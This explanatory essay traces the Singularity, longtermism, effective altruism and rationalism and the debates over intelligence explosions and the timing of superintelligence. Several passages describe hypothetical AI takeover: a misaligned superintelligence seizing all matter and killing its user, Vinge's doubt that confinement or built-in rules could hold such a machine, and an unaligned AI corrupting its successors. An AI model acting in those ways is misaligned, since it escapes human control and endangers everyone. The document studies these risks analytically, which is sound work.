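# The Singularity, longtermism, effective altruism and rationalism as ways of thinking about advanced AI

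## What the four frameworks are and how they came to overlap

The Singularity, longtermism, effective altruism and rationalism have shaped how researchers, donors and company founders think about advanced artificial intelligence. They took form between the 1990s and the 2010s, largely among people who read the same mailing lists and blogs, and many people hold more than one of them. But they are different kinds of thing. The Singularity is a forecast about technology, while longtermism is a claim about what matters morally. Effective altruism is a practical project and the movement of people engaged in it. Rationalism is a community with a method for forming beliefs and making decisions, unrelated to Descartes's philosophy of the same name. Some critics treat all four as parts of a single ideology, which they label TESCREAL.

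### Four definitions

The Singularity in its present sense comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on steady improvement in computer hardware, and he described several routes: a single computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent, a large computer network that becomes so together with its users, links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biological improvement of the human brain.

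The Singularity would come from a feedback loop, an idea Vinge took from the statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The product would be a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he thought our models of the future stop working at that point. Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea to a wide readership, put the date at 2045.

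The forecast does not imply that the event would be good, and Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. People who expect the Singularity and act to bring it about, or to make it go well, call themselves Singularitarians.

Longtermism is the newest of the four terms. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed it in October 2017 for the view that the value of our actions depends above all on how they affect the very long-run future. He later renamed that view strong longtermism and used "longtermism" for the milder view that "positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority of our time". Under the strong view, it is the key priority rather than one among others. MacAskill guessed that most people would find the milder view attractive, but even supporters of the strong one admit that it is unintuitive.

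He and the philosopher Hilary Greaves also worked out a more exact form of strong longtermism. In this version, the best option in a wide class of decisions, judged in advance, is one of the fairly small group with the best expected effects on the very long run, for instance from a thousand years on. A person choosing could then rank the options by their far-future effects and use near-term effects only to choose among the top-ranked ones. The usual case for longtermism rests on the moral premise that future people matter as much as people alive today, and on two empirical premises, that there may be a great many future people and that we can affect how their lives go.

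MacAskill also led the drafting of the standard definition of effective altruism (EA). *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) describes an intellectual and practical project of using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and then acting on the findings. MacAskill deliberately left duties out of the definition. "The most good" refers to what each pound or hour achieves, and someone can take part without believing that anybody is obliged to give. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% wanted no requirement of sacrifice in the definition. But in a 2017 survey of 1,843 self-selected members, 56.5% described EA as a duty or obligation and 37.7% as an opportunity. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about giving inspired much of the movement, also includes a duty, describing effective altruism as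 the idea that we *should* do the most good we can.

MacAskill proposed, as a working hypothesis, that "good" means wellbeing and that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. His formal statement of this compares only worlds that contain exactly the same people, so it leaves open whether adding more happy people makes the world better.

Rationalism grew up around the community blog LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a largely self-educated writer on AI, founded in 2009. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, Yudkowsky (2009) distinguished epistemic rationality, "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs", from instrumental rationality, "systematically achieving your values". He judges beliefs by probability theory and actions by decision theory. He gives an example from psychology experiments, in which people can judge it more likely that a man called Bill is an accountant who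 plays jazz than that Bill plays jazz. This violates probability theory, because every accountant who plays jazz is a jazz player, and two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is on its own.

An ideal reasoner in this sense holds beliefs that fit together as probabilities and chooses the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Nobody can do the full calculation for a real problem. Yudkowsky gave this as the reason for having a whole website instead of one page of axioms. He said people have to learn their own biases and find ways around them. The method applies to any goal, so a rationalist can be an altruist or an egoist.

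### Existential risk and alignment

Before longtermism had a name, people with longtermist views mostly described themselves as interested in reducing existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined that term fifteen years before the name appeared. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

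Extinction is only one way to meet the definition, since humanity could also survive but lose its prospects for good. Bostrom excluded even a worldwide Nazi-style regime if it fell after a decade, because humanity could recover. He used probability to mean the best estimate available at the time. The first atomic test in 1945 therefore counts as an existential risk, because some of those involved feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, although later physics showed that it could not have. He ranked sudden extinction scenarios roughly by likelihood and placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living.

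Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. This is difficult because a machine acts on the goal it has, which may differ from the goal people meant to give it. Bostrom imagined someone asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. It does this because the instruction omitted everything else the person cared about, not because it is malicious or has malfunctioned. People can notice and correct such a mistake in a weak system, but they might not get the chance with a superintelligence, so those who worry about this kind of disaster want to solve alignment before anyone builds one. Early writers used the term "Friendly AI", and "alignment" came into use only in the 2010s.

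### How the people came together

The oldest meeting place was the Extropian movement, which the philosopher Max More started in the late 1980s. Extropians expected science and technology to let people live indefinitely, and their journal *Extropy* and their 1990s email list covered AI, nanotechnology and uploading minds to computers. Bostrom wrote to the list, and More (1997), in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, replied to him that an Extropian did not have to be a libertarian. The economist Robin Hanson published in the journal, and its online edition carried a critical discussion of Vinge's Singularity in 1998. Yudkowsky belonged to the same circle, according to an older version of the Wikipedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996.

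In 2000 Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute stated on its tax forms that its purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. MIRI says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that it turned to alignment between 2000 and 2003. Bostrom's 2002 paper shows how small this community was. He cited Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky on superintelligence and thanked Brian Atkins, Hanson and Singer for comments or discussions.

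The rationalist community began partly as a recruiting effort for AI safety. Yudkowsky argued with people on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and the far future, and grew frustrated with how they reasoned. After making too little progress on AI safety directly, he decided to teach the thinking skills he believed such research required, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. From November 2006 he and Hanson were the main writers of a group blog, Overcoming Bias, where Bostrom was also a listed contributor. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the initial material for LessWrong.

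Effective altruism, by contrast, began with charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, with MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income for life. A sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, soon extended the approach to careers. The two groups needed a legal parent, and in December 2011 seventeen people voted on its name, choosing the Centre for Effective Altruism. Until then the usual term for someone who lived this way had been "super-hardcore do-gooder". MacAskill's 2014 post *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* lists some of the rejected names, including Rational Altruist Community and Effective Utilitarian Community. MacAskill had not expected the phrase to catch on, because the new centre was not meant to have a public presence. Readers commenting on the post found earlier uses of the phrase on a page of the SL4 wiki from January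 2003 and in something Yudkowsky wrote in 2007.

Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, so the charity project and the study of existential risk had people in common from early on. In 2017, while Ord was writing a book on existential risk, he and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began looking for a better name for what they and their colleagues cared about. MacAskill's term "longtermism" came out of those discussions.

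Donors also linked the groups. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which grew out of it. Open Philanthropy advised the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI received nearly $900,000 more through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Karnofsky, Ord, Singer and Nate Soares of MIRI also endorsed the definition of effective altruism that the Centre for Effective Altruism published.

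### Five questions for comparing them

Someone can accept one of these frameworks without accepting the rest, though this is easy to miss because their supporters share friends and funders. It is easier to see what each framework contributes if we separate the questions that a person worried about advanced AI has to answer.

| Question | Singularity | Longtermism | Effective altruism | Rationalism |
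|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen, and when? | Superhuman intelligence, then runaway change; 2005–2030 for Vinge | Open | Open | Open, but offers a way to estimate |
| What decides whether it goes well? | Partly answered: competition and starting conditions, for Vinge | Open | Open | Open; alignment is Yudkowsky's own answer |
| Whose lives count? | Open | Future people as much as present people | Everyone equally, as a first approximation | Open |
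| How to decide under uncertainty? | Open | Open; supporters mostly use expected value | Evidence and careful reasoning | Probability theory and expected value |
| What to do now? | Open | Improve the long-term future, by means left open | Whatever does most good with the resources at hand | Open, beyond learning to think better |

People in these circles discuss the opening question using timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Of the four frameworks, only the Singularity includes a predicted date. MacAskill wanted "longtermism" to be compatible with any view of the facts, including the view that AI will matter little.

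Vinge had a partial answer to the question of what decides the outcome. He thought the economic and military advantages of automation were so large that a law against building superhuman machines would only ensure that someone else built them first. He also doubted that physical confinement or built-in rules could hold such a machine, but he thought people could still set the starting conditions. Yudkowsky thought alignment would decide the outcome, though a person can use his method of reasoning and reach a different answer. People sum up their view of the danger as their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

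Longtermists take their strongest position on whose lives count. Many of them think extinction would be bad mainly because it would prevent future people from ever living. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so the absence of those future generations is not a loss to anyone. The danger from AI can still look enormous on that view. If there is a 5% chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive, the expected toll is 400 million deaths, without counting future generations. Someone can therefore worry about existential risk without being a longtermist, and a longtermist might care more about better political institutions or faster economic growth than about existential risk.

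Rationalists have the most definite account of how to decide under uncertainty. Effective altruists are committed to using evidence in a broad sense, including randomised trials where possible and theoretical models where trials are impossible, as with the probability of human extinction. Bostrom proposed that altruists maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He named this principle Maxipok and presented it as a rule of thumb, because people have other moral aims besides preventing such disasters.

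Effective altruism centers on the question of what to do now, and its definition does not fix an answer in advance. For 2016 alone, MacAskill credited the movement with providing bednets that protected 6.5 million children from malaria, sparing 360 million hens from cages, and helping to make technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine-learning research. Vinge's practical suggestion was to do more work on amplifying human intelligence, for example through teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, because he thought this was an easier way to reach superhuman ability than building a mind from scratch.

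## How the Singularity forecast led Kurzweil and Yudkowsky to opposite advice

By the end of the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky both expected machines to overtake human intelligence within decades. Kurzweil, an inventor of music synthesizers and reading machines for blind people, has argued ever since that research should go ahead because people would die if it stopped. Yudkowsky at first wanted research to go even faster, but later warned that a superintelligence without carefully chosen goals would kill everyone. They disagree in large part because they mean different things by the Singularity.

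### Three claims that share a name

Yudkowsky distinguished three meanings of "Singularity" in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He called them Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

Kurzweil's version of the Singularity is known as Accelerating Change. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which let forecasters date inventions in advance. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the essay behind his 2005 book, Kurzweil argued that evolution, biological or technological, uses the best methods of one stage to produce the next, and that a process attracts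 more resources as it becomes more effective. In his view, any single method eventually reaches its limits, but another takes over. For example, he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and computing to keep improving by other means.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a plot of how much calculating speed $1,000 had bought, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. From this and other trends he concluded that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice today's rate, it produces what would take 20 years at today's rate. The second decade produces 40 years' worth, and the first half of the third, at eight times today's rate, produces another 40, so a century's worth of progress takes only 25 years. Continuing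 the calculation gives about 20,000 years' worth for the whole twenty-first century. These larger figures are much less reliable than the plot, because speed per dollar is easy to measure but "a year of progress" has no agreed unit.

Kurzweil expects an AI to be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and the Singularity to come in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, notes that he treats the Singularity as inevitable.

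The Event Horizon is Vinge's version of the Singularity, and the original meaning of the word. It holds that minds smarter than ours would make a future different in kind from anything we know. In the strong form of this claim, nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing at its level. Vinge thought most speculation pictured superintelligence as a human mind running very fast, which he considered the weak kind. A dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would still not reach any human insight, and he thought strong superintelligence might be as far beyond us as we are beyond the dog.

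But a weak chess player can predict that Deep Blue will win without predicting any of its moves. Kurzweil also rejects the strong claim that nothing about life after the Singularity can be predicted. He thinks people can already say meaningful things about it, and that they will understand more as they merge with their technology.

The Intelligence Explosion is Yudkowsky's own version of the Singularity. Its core claim is the feedback loop I. J. Good described. Its strong claim is that the loop runs away, like a nuclear chain reaction, and produces superintelligence before it reaches any physical limit.

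Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. Extending today's computing trends to 2099 contradicts Vinge, who thought such predictions impossible. It also contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which progress would speed up sharply once machines did the research. Kurzweil's dates leave sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity. That gap makes sense if progress follows a smooth curve, but it could be far shorter if each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

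### How an intelligence explosion would work

Good (1966) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine, by which he meant one far better than any person at every intellectual task. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quoted this passage and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

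The argument has these steps:

1. People build a machine that is better at designing AI than the best human designers.
2. The machine designs a successor more capable than itself.
3. The successor is also better at designing AI, because that is one of the abilities that improved.
4. The process repeats, and each round brings enough improvement, soon enough, to keep it going.
5. It reaches superintelligence before it runs into a limit.

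Good's definition makes the second step plausible, but it does not show that the improvements would continue or how far they would go. Most later disputes are about these two questions.

A simple model shows why the size of each improvement matters. Suppose the first AI has an ability of 100, in arbitrary units, and its first round of self-improvement adds 10. Each later gain equals the previous gain multiplied by a fixed number, which we'll call the return.

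| Return | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 119 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 110 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| 1.5 | 110 | 232 | 1,233 | 66,585 |

With a return of 0.5, the gains shrink and ability never passes 120, while with a return of 1.5 it passes 66,000 by the twentieth round. Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear fission works the same way, because a chain reaction grows only if each fission triggers more than one other on average.

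The table counts rounds but doesn't show how long they take. If every round takes a year, a return of 1.5 eventually gives growth of about 50% a year, which is fast but never reaches infinity. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Ability then grows without limit by the end of the second year, even if each round adds only 10. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each round takes the "generation time". He shows that growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. He expects the most explosive phase to end when that time can shrink no further.

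Economists usually describe the loop as continuous, with an equation such as dA/dt = kA^r. Here A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k is a constant, and r describes the returns. With r = 1, ability doubles at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so ability becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, since some limit would take over first, but the equation could still fit well while AI becomes many times more capable.

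He also found a kind of growth that this equation leaves out. If dA/dt = A log A, ability eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil's "double exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, is of this kind. Kurzweil said that his Singularity involves no mathematical break and would look like one only to people with our present abilities.

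### Kurzweil's case against delay

Kurzweil expects humans to merge with superintelligence. According to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he told an audience in October 2025 that molecule-sized robots would enter our brains through the capillaries in the 2030s and connect them to the cloud. By 2045, he said, people would have fully merged with AI, and their intelligence would expand a millionfold. He had earlier predicted a billionfold expansion. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* describes his career as an attempt to replace the image of AI as an external threat, like the computer HAL in *2001*, with an image of humans and AI fusing. In his view, the new intelligence would continue human civilisation because people will have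 built it from human designs and merged with it.

Kurzweil made his case against delay in a dispute with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In 2000 Joy proposed that researchers give up whole fields, such as nanotechnology, which might produce machines that copy themselves out of control. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real and said he had helped bring them to Joy's attention. But he asked whether we should tell millions of people with cancer that we are cancelling new treatments because someone might misuse the technology. He also thought a broad ban would drive research underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, including terrorists. He supported regulation, technical defences and narrow bans, for example on machines that can replicate in the natural environment.

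Kurzweil cited computer viruses as a hopeful precedent because the damage they had done was much smaller than the benefits of computers. He granted that viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought people would respond far more vigorously to a lethal threat. This argument is reassuring only if the early accidents are small enough for people to learn from them.

Kurzweil used much the same reasoning when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) refused to sign. He found the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague and expected companies and countries that paused to fall behind those that didn't. He also thought more specific measures could address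 the safety concerns without delaying medicine, education and renewable energy.

Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing make delay look even worse. He told the MIT audience that by about 2032 medical progress would give people back a year of life for every year they lived, and more after that. If he is right, someone who dies shortly before then misses a much longer life, so even a short delay could do great harm. But he also said that the threats from AI are real, and he called it a "moral imperative" to realise the promise of new technologies while controlling the danger.

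But Kurzweil's hope that we will merge with AI depends on the order of events. He puts human-level AI in 2029 and the brain robots in the 2030s, so on his schedule the most capable minds might be separate from us for some years. People could catch up if AI improved slowly during those years, but they might not have time in an intelligence explosion.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The young Yudkowsky was even more impatient than Kurzweil. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes him calling the fastest possible route to the Singularity the "Interim Meaning of Life", because Yudkowsky expected the Singularity to solve many of the world's greatest problems. He helped found the Singularity Institute to bring it about sooner.

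Yudkowsky described how he changed his mind in a series of autobiographical posts in 2008. As a teenager he had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it, so he saw no need to give it good goals and thought each day of delay prolonged avoidable suffering. He came to see that a mind can be extremely good at achieving goals without sharing ours, and that most of the goals it might have leave no room for human beings. By the early 2000s he had concluded that the machine he had wanted to build as fast as possible could have killed everyone.

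Yudkowsky still believed in an intelligence explosion, and this made alignment more urgent. The machine that starts the cycle of self-improvement also shapes its successors, and Ord notes that a single unaligned AI might deliberately corrupt every later one. He adds that rapid self-improvement would probably speed up AI's abilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond, and that big jumps would leave no moderately powerful systems whose failures people could learn from. Good had mentioned only in passing that the machine must be docile. For Yudkowsky, this condition therefore became the main problem, and he wanted people to solve it before anyone built the machine. His later reasons for thinking that current methods will fail are the subject of a separate dispute.

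Yudkowsky and Kurzweil disagree mainly about what happens by default. Both count the lives that a good outcome would save. Kurzweil thinks people can correct mistakes along the way, as they have with earlier technologies, so waiting seems to lose many lives for little benefit. Yudkowsky thinks a mistake with the first superintelligence would be final. If he is right, haste would lose far more lives than delay.

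### The debate with Hanson over sudden change

In late 2008, Robin Hanson challenged Yudkowsky's picture of the intelligence explosion on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Both men expected AI to bring very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky thought it could begin suddenly and in one place. A single project might find a design that could improve itself, and the resulting system could overtake the rest of the world in weeks or even hours. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to cities and moon landings. People still call this the "FOOM" debate, after Yudkowsky's word for this rapid self-improvement.

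Hanson argued from economic history. Farming and then industry had each made the world economy grow many times faster, but no single farm or factory had taken over the world, because others copied and traded the improvements. He thought intelligence consists mostly of many useful tools and pieces of knowledge, which no single project could produce faster than everyone else combined. He thought the next great speed-up would more likely come from computer copies of human brains and spread through the whole economy.

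The disagreement affects what people should do. If one system can become far more capable than everyone else, its goals will determine the future, so its builders have to get those goals right before that happens. If many systems improve side by side, rivals and laws can restrain each of them, and people have more chances to fix mistakes.

The debate ended without agreement. In a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky considered it an open problem how fast a mind would grow by using its intelligence to improve itself, and whether the explosion would be local or distributed. He has since come to think that ordinary improvements by human researchers might produce dangerous leaps even before AI starts to improve itself. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects it to begin gradually. Much of the progress in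 modern AI comes from one general method, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better, but several companies have that method, and it depends on enormous amounts of data and hardware, as Hanson would have expected.

### Chalmers, Thorstad and the question of returns

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers made the explosion argument more formal. He imagined a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument for such a machine relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that any increase in a designer's intelligence brings a proportional increase in its skill at building intelligent machines. If a 10% improvement in the designer produces at least a 10% improvement in the next design, the gains don't shrink from one design to the next. Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average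 person. He thought a fairly small difference in design ability had allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important.

Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is weak evidence about whether returns would hold up through many rounds of self-improvement. He also suspects that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so design ability may not increase with intelligence.

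More broadly, Thorstad complains that the singularity hypothesis makes an extraordinary claim about growth without extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models from 2014, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 forecast, based on extrapolating past growth, that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion.

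He expects AI progress to slow for similar reasons. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. A single bottleneck can also limit overall speed. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Physical limits on energy, materials and transistor size also make progress harder.

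Thorstad also doubts that better hardware brings equally large gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponentially more computing power brought roughly steady gains on the usual measures. But whether progress looks steady depends on the measure. As a chess program's rating rises steadily, it beats its original version by ever more lopsided scores, and nobody knows which scale best reflects the ability to do AI research.

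The strongest replies allow for ideas getting harder to find. They start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones, dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β), in which A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls over time. But if AI does the research, every gain in its efficiency lets the same computers run more researchers, so L becomes C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, and growth explodes whenever λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6, for example, a β of 0.4 gives an exponent of 1.2, so each doubling of A comes sooner than the last, while a β of 0.8 gives an exponent of 0.8, so each doubling takes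 longer.

This weakens one of Thorstad's best examples. Chip researchers became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace by spending far more on research. In an intelligence explosion, AI would supply the extra researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches the same kind of threshold with a model in which combined returns must exceed 1.

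Nobody has measured the returns well enough to say which side of the threshold AI research is on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) found the most detailed estimates, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, inconclusive, though it advised preparing for an explosion. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson's *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025) used the same estimates to defend the hypothesis against its philosophical critics. When Kirk-Giannini presented the draft online, a reader found an error. The corrected 90% range for one of the estimates ran from 0.82 to 2.42, which is consistent with progress either fizzling out or exploding.

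The same reader questioned whether twice as many AI researchers would do twice as much research, since they would all be copies with the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copying a talented engineer called Ava. The copies could learn different things and work on different problems, while a company that hired ordinary engineers would have to hire weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few Avas would help but expected a company staffed only by Avas to become a "groupthink factory". If the reader is right, λ would be lower and an explosion harder to start.

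Thorstad's worry about bottlenecks is most serious for the computing power that researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how easily extra thinking can replace extra computing power. If the replacement is easy, better software alone could produce an explosion. If it isn't, an explosion would require past discoveries to speed up new ones so strongly that human researchers could have set it off without AI. That hardly fits the slow progress of most research. Even if software alone falls short, AI might still produce an explosion by helping to design better chips and build more chip factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes these wider loops, which would be slower because a chip factory takes far longer to build than a model takes to train.

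Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from the strong one that Thorstad attacks. They think the weak version has much better arguments and is nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that AI could still improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety.

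Thorstad's objections seem strong against a jump to superintelligence within days, but much weaker against a few years of accelerating progress. He is right that a slower rise would give people more time to respond, and that anyone who still predicts human extinction would have to explain how less powerful machines could cause it. But a few years might not be enough to solve alignment, so Yudkowsky could be right to worry even if his fastest scenario is wrong.

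### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose name plays on effective altruism, began on Twitter in 2022 and took up Kurzweil's side of the argument more combatively. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified its best-known founder, who posted as "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had started an AI hardware company. Verdon and his allies describe life, markets and technology as parts of one physical process that captures and uses ever more energy. They think people should speed up this process, and they don't insist that humans remain its most intelligent product.

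The investor Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He called for deliberate acceleration to fulfil Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and listed Kurzweil and Beff Jezos among his "patron saints". He also took the argument about delay further than Kurzweil had. He wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that if an AI that could have prevented a death was blocked, that death was "a form of murder".

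Kurzweil wanted regulators to watch dangerous technologies and researchers to give up the worst of them. Andreessen put "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" on a list of ideas he called enemies.

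## Bostrom's two calculations of when superintelligence should arrive

Nick Bostrom has twice weighed Kurzweil's concern, the people who will die while the world waits for better technology, against Yudkowsky's, the people a mistake would kill. He reached very different results, mainly because he counted different people each time. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. In 2026 he counted only people who already exist and found that launching a superintelligence fairly soon could be worth a high risk of killing everyone.

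### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began with the starlight that now goes unused. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars, and supposed that an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each, or 10^23 people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settling the supercluster is delayed. With simulated minds running on computers, he put the loss at about 10^29 lives a second.

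Bostrom gave reducing existential risk priority over speed, even though these figures seem to favor hurrying. A delay removes only the first part of the future, while extinction removes all of it. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years and every year of it is equally valuable. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point is then worth ten million years, while a ten-year delay loses at most ten. Galaxies last for several billion years, so a one-point cut in existential risk is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians could replace their usual rule with the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

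The paper became a founding text of longtermism. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an EA Forum post, identifies it as the source of the belief that AI needs a different kind of analysis from other policy questions. The paper's conclusion also changed the meaning of "astronomical waste", the phrase in its title. Bostrom used it for the loss from delay, but *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry for effective altruists, notes that writers now usually mean the loss from never expanding at all.

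Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view in the 2003 paper. On that view, extinction would be bad because it would take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. He placed this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some living people would survive to benefit from very advanced technology, perhaps for billions of years. They could benefit only if the technology arrived before they died. Someone who cares about existing people would therefore have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age.

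### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom (2026) worked out that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world that doesn't build superintelligence isn't safe either.

His simplest model allows only two choices, launching a superintelligence now or never. Let p be the probability that the launch kills everyone, L₀ the average number of years people have left without it, and L₁ the number they would have if it went well. Launching raises life expectancy if

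(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, or equivalently p < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom set L₀ at 40 years, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For L₁ he assumed that superintelligence would cure ageing and everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Someone with a 97% chance of immediate death and a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years would live 42 more years on average, slightly more than the 40 they can expect now.

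If success added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom told a reader that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily to rebut the claim that even moderate risks from AI must shorten people's lives. The calculation rebuts that claim, but it leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk might be lower, and it treats a year of life in the distant future as being as valuable as next year.

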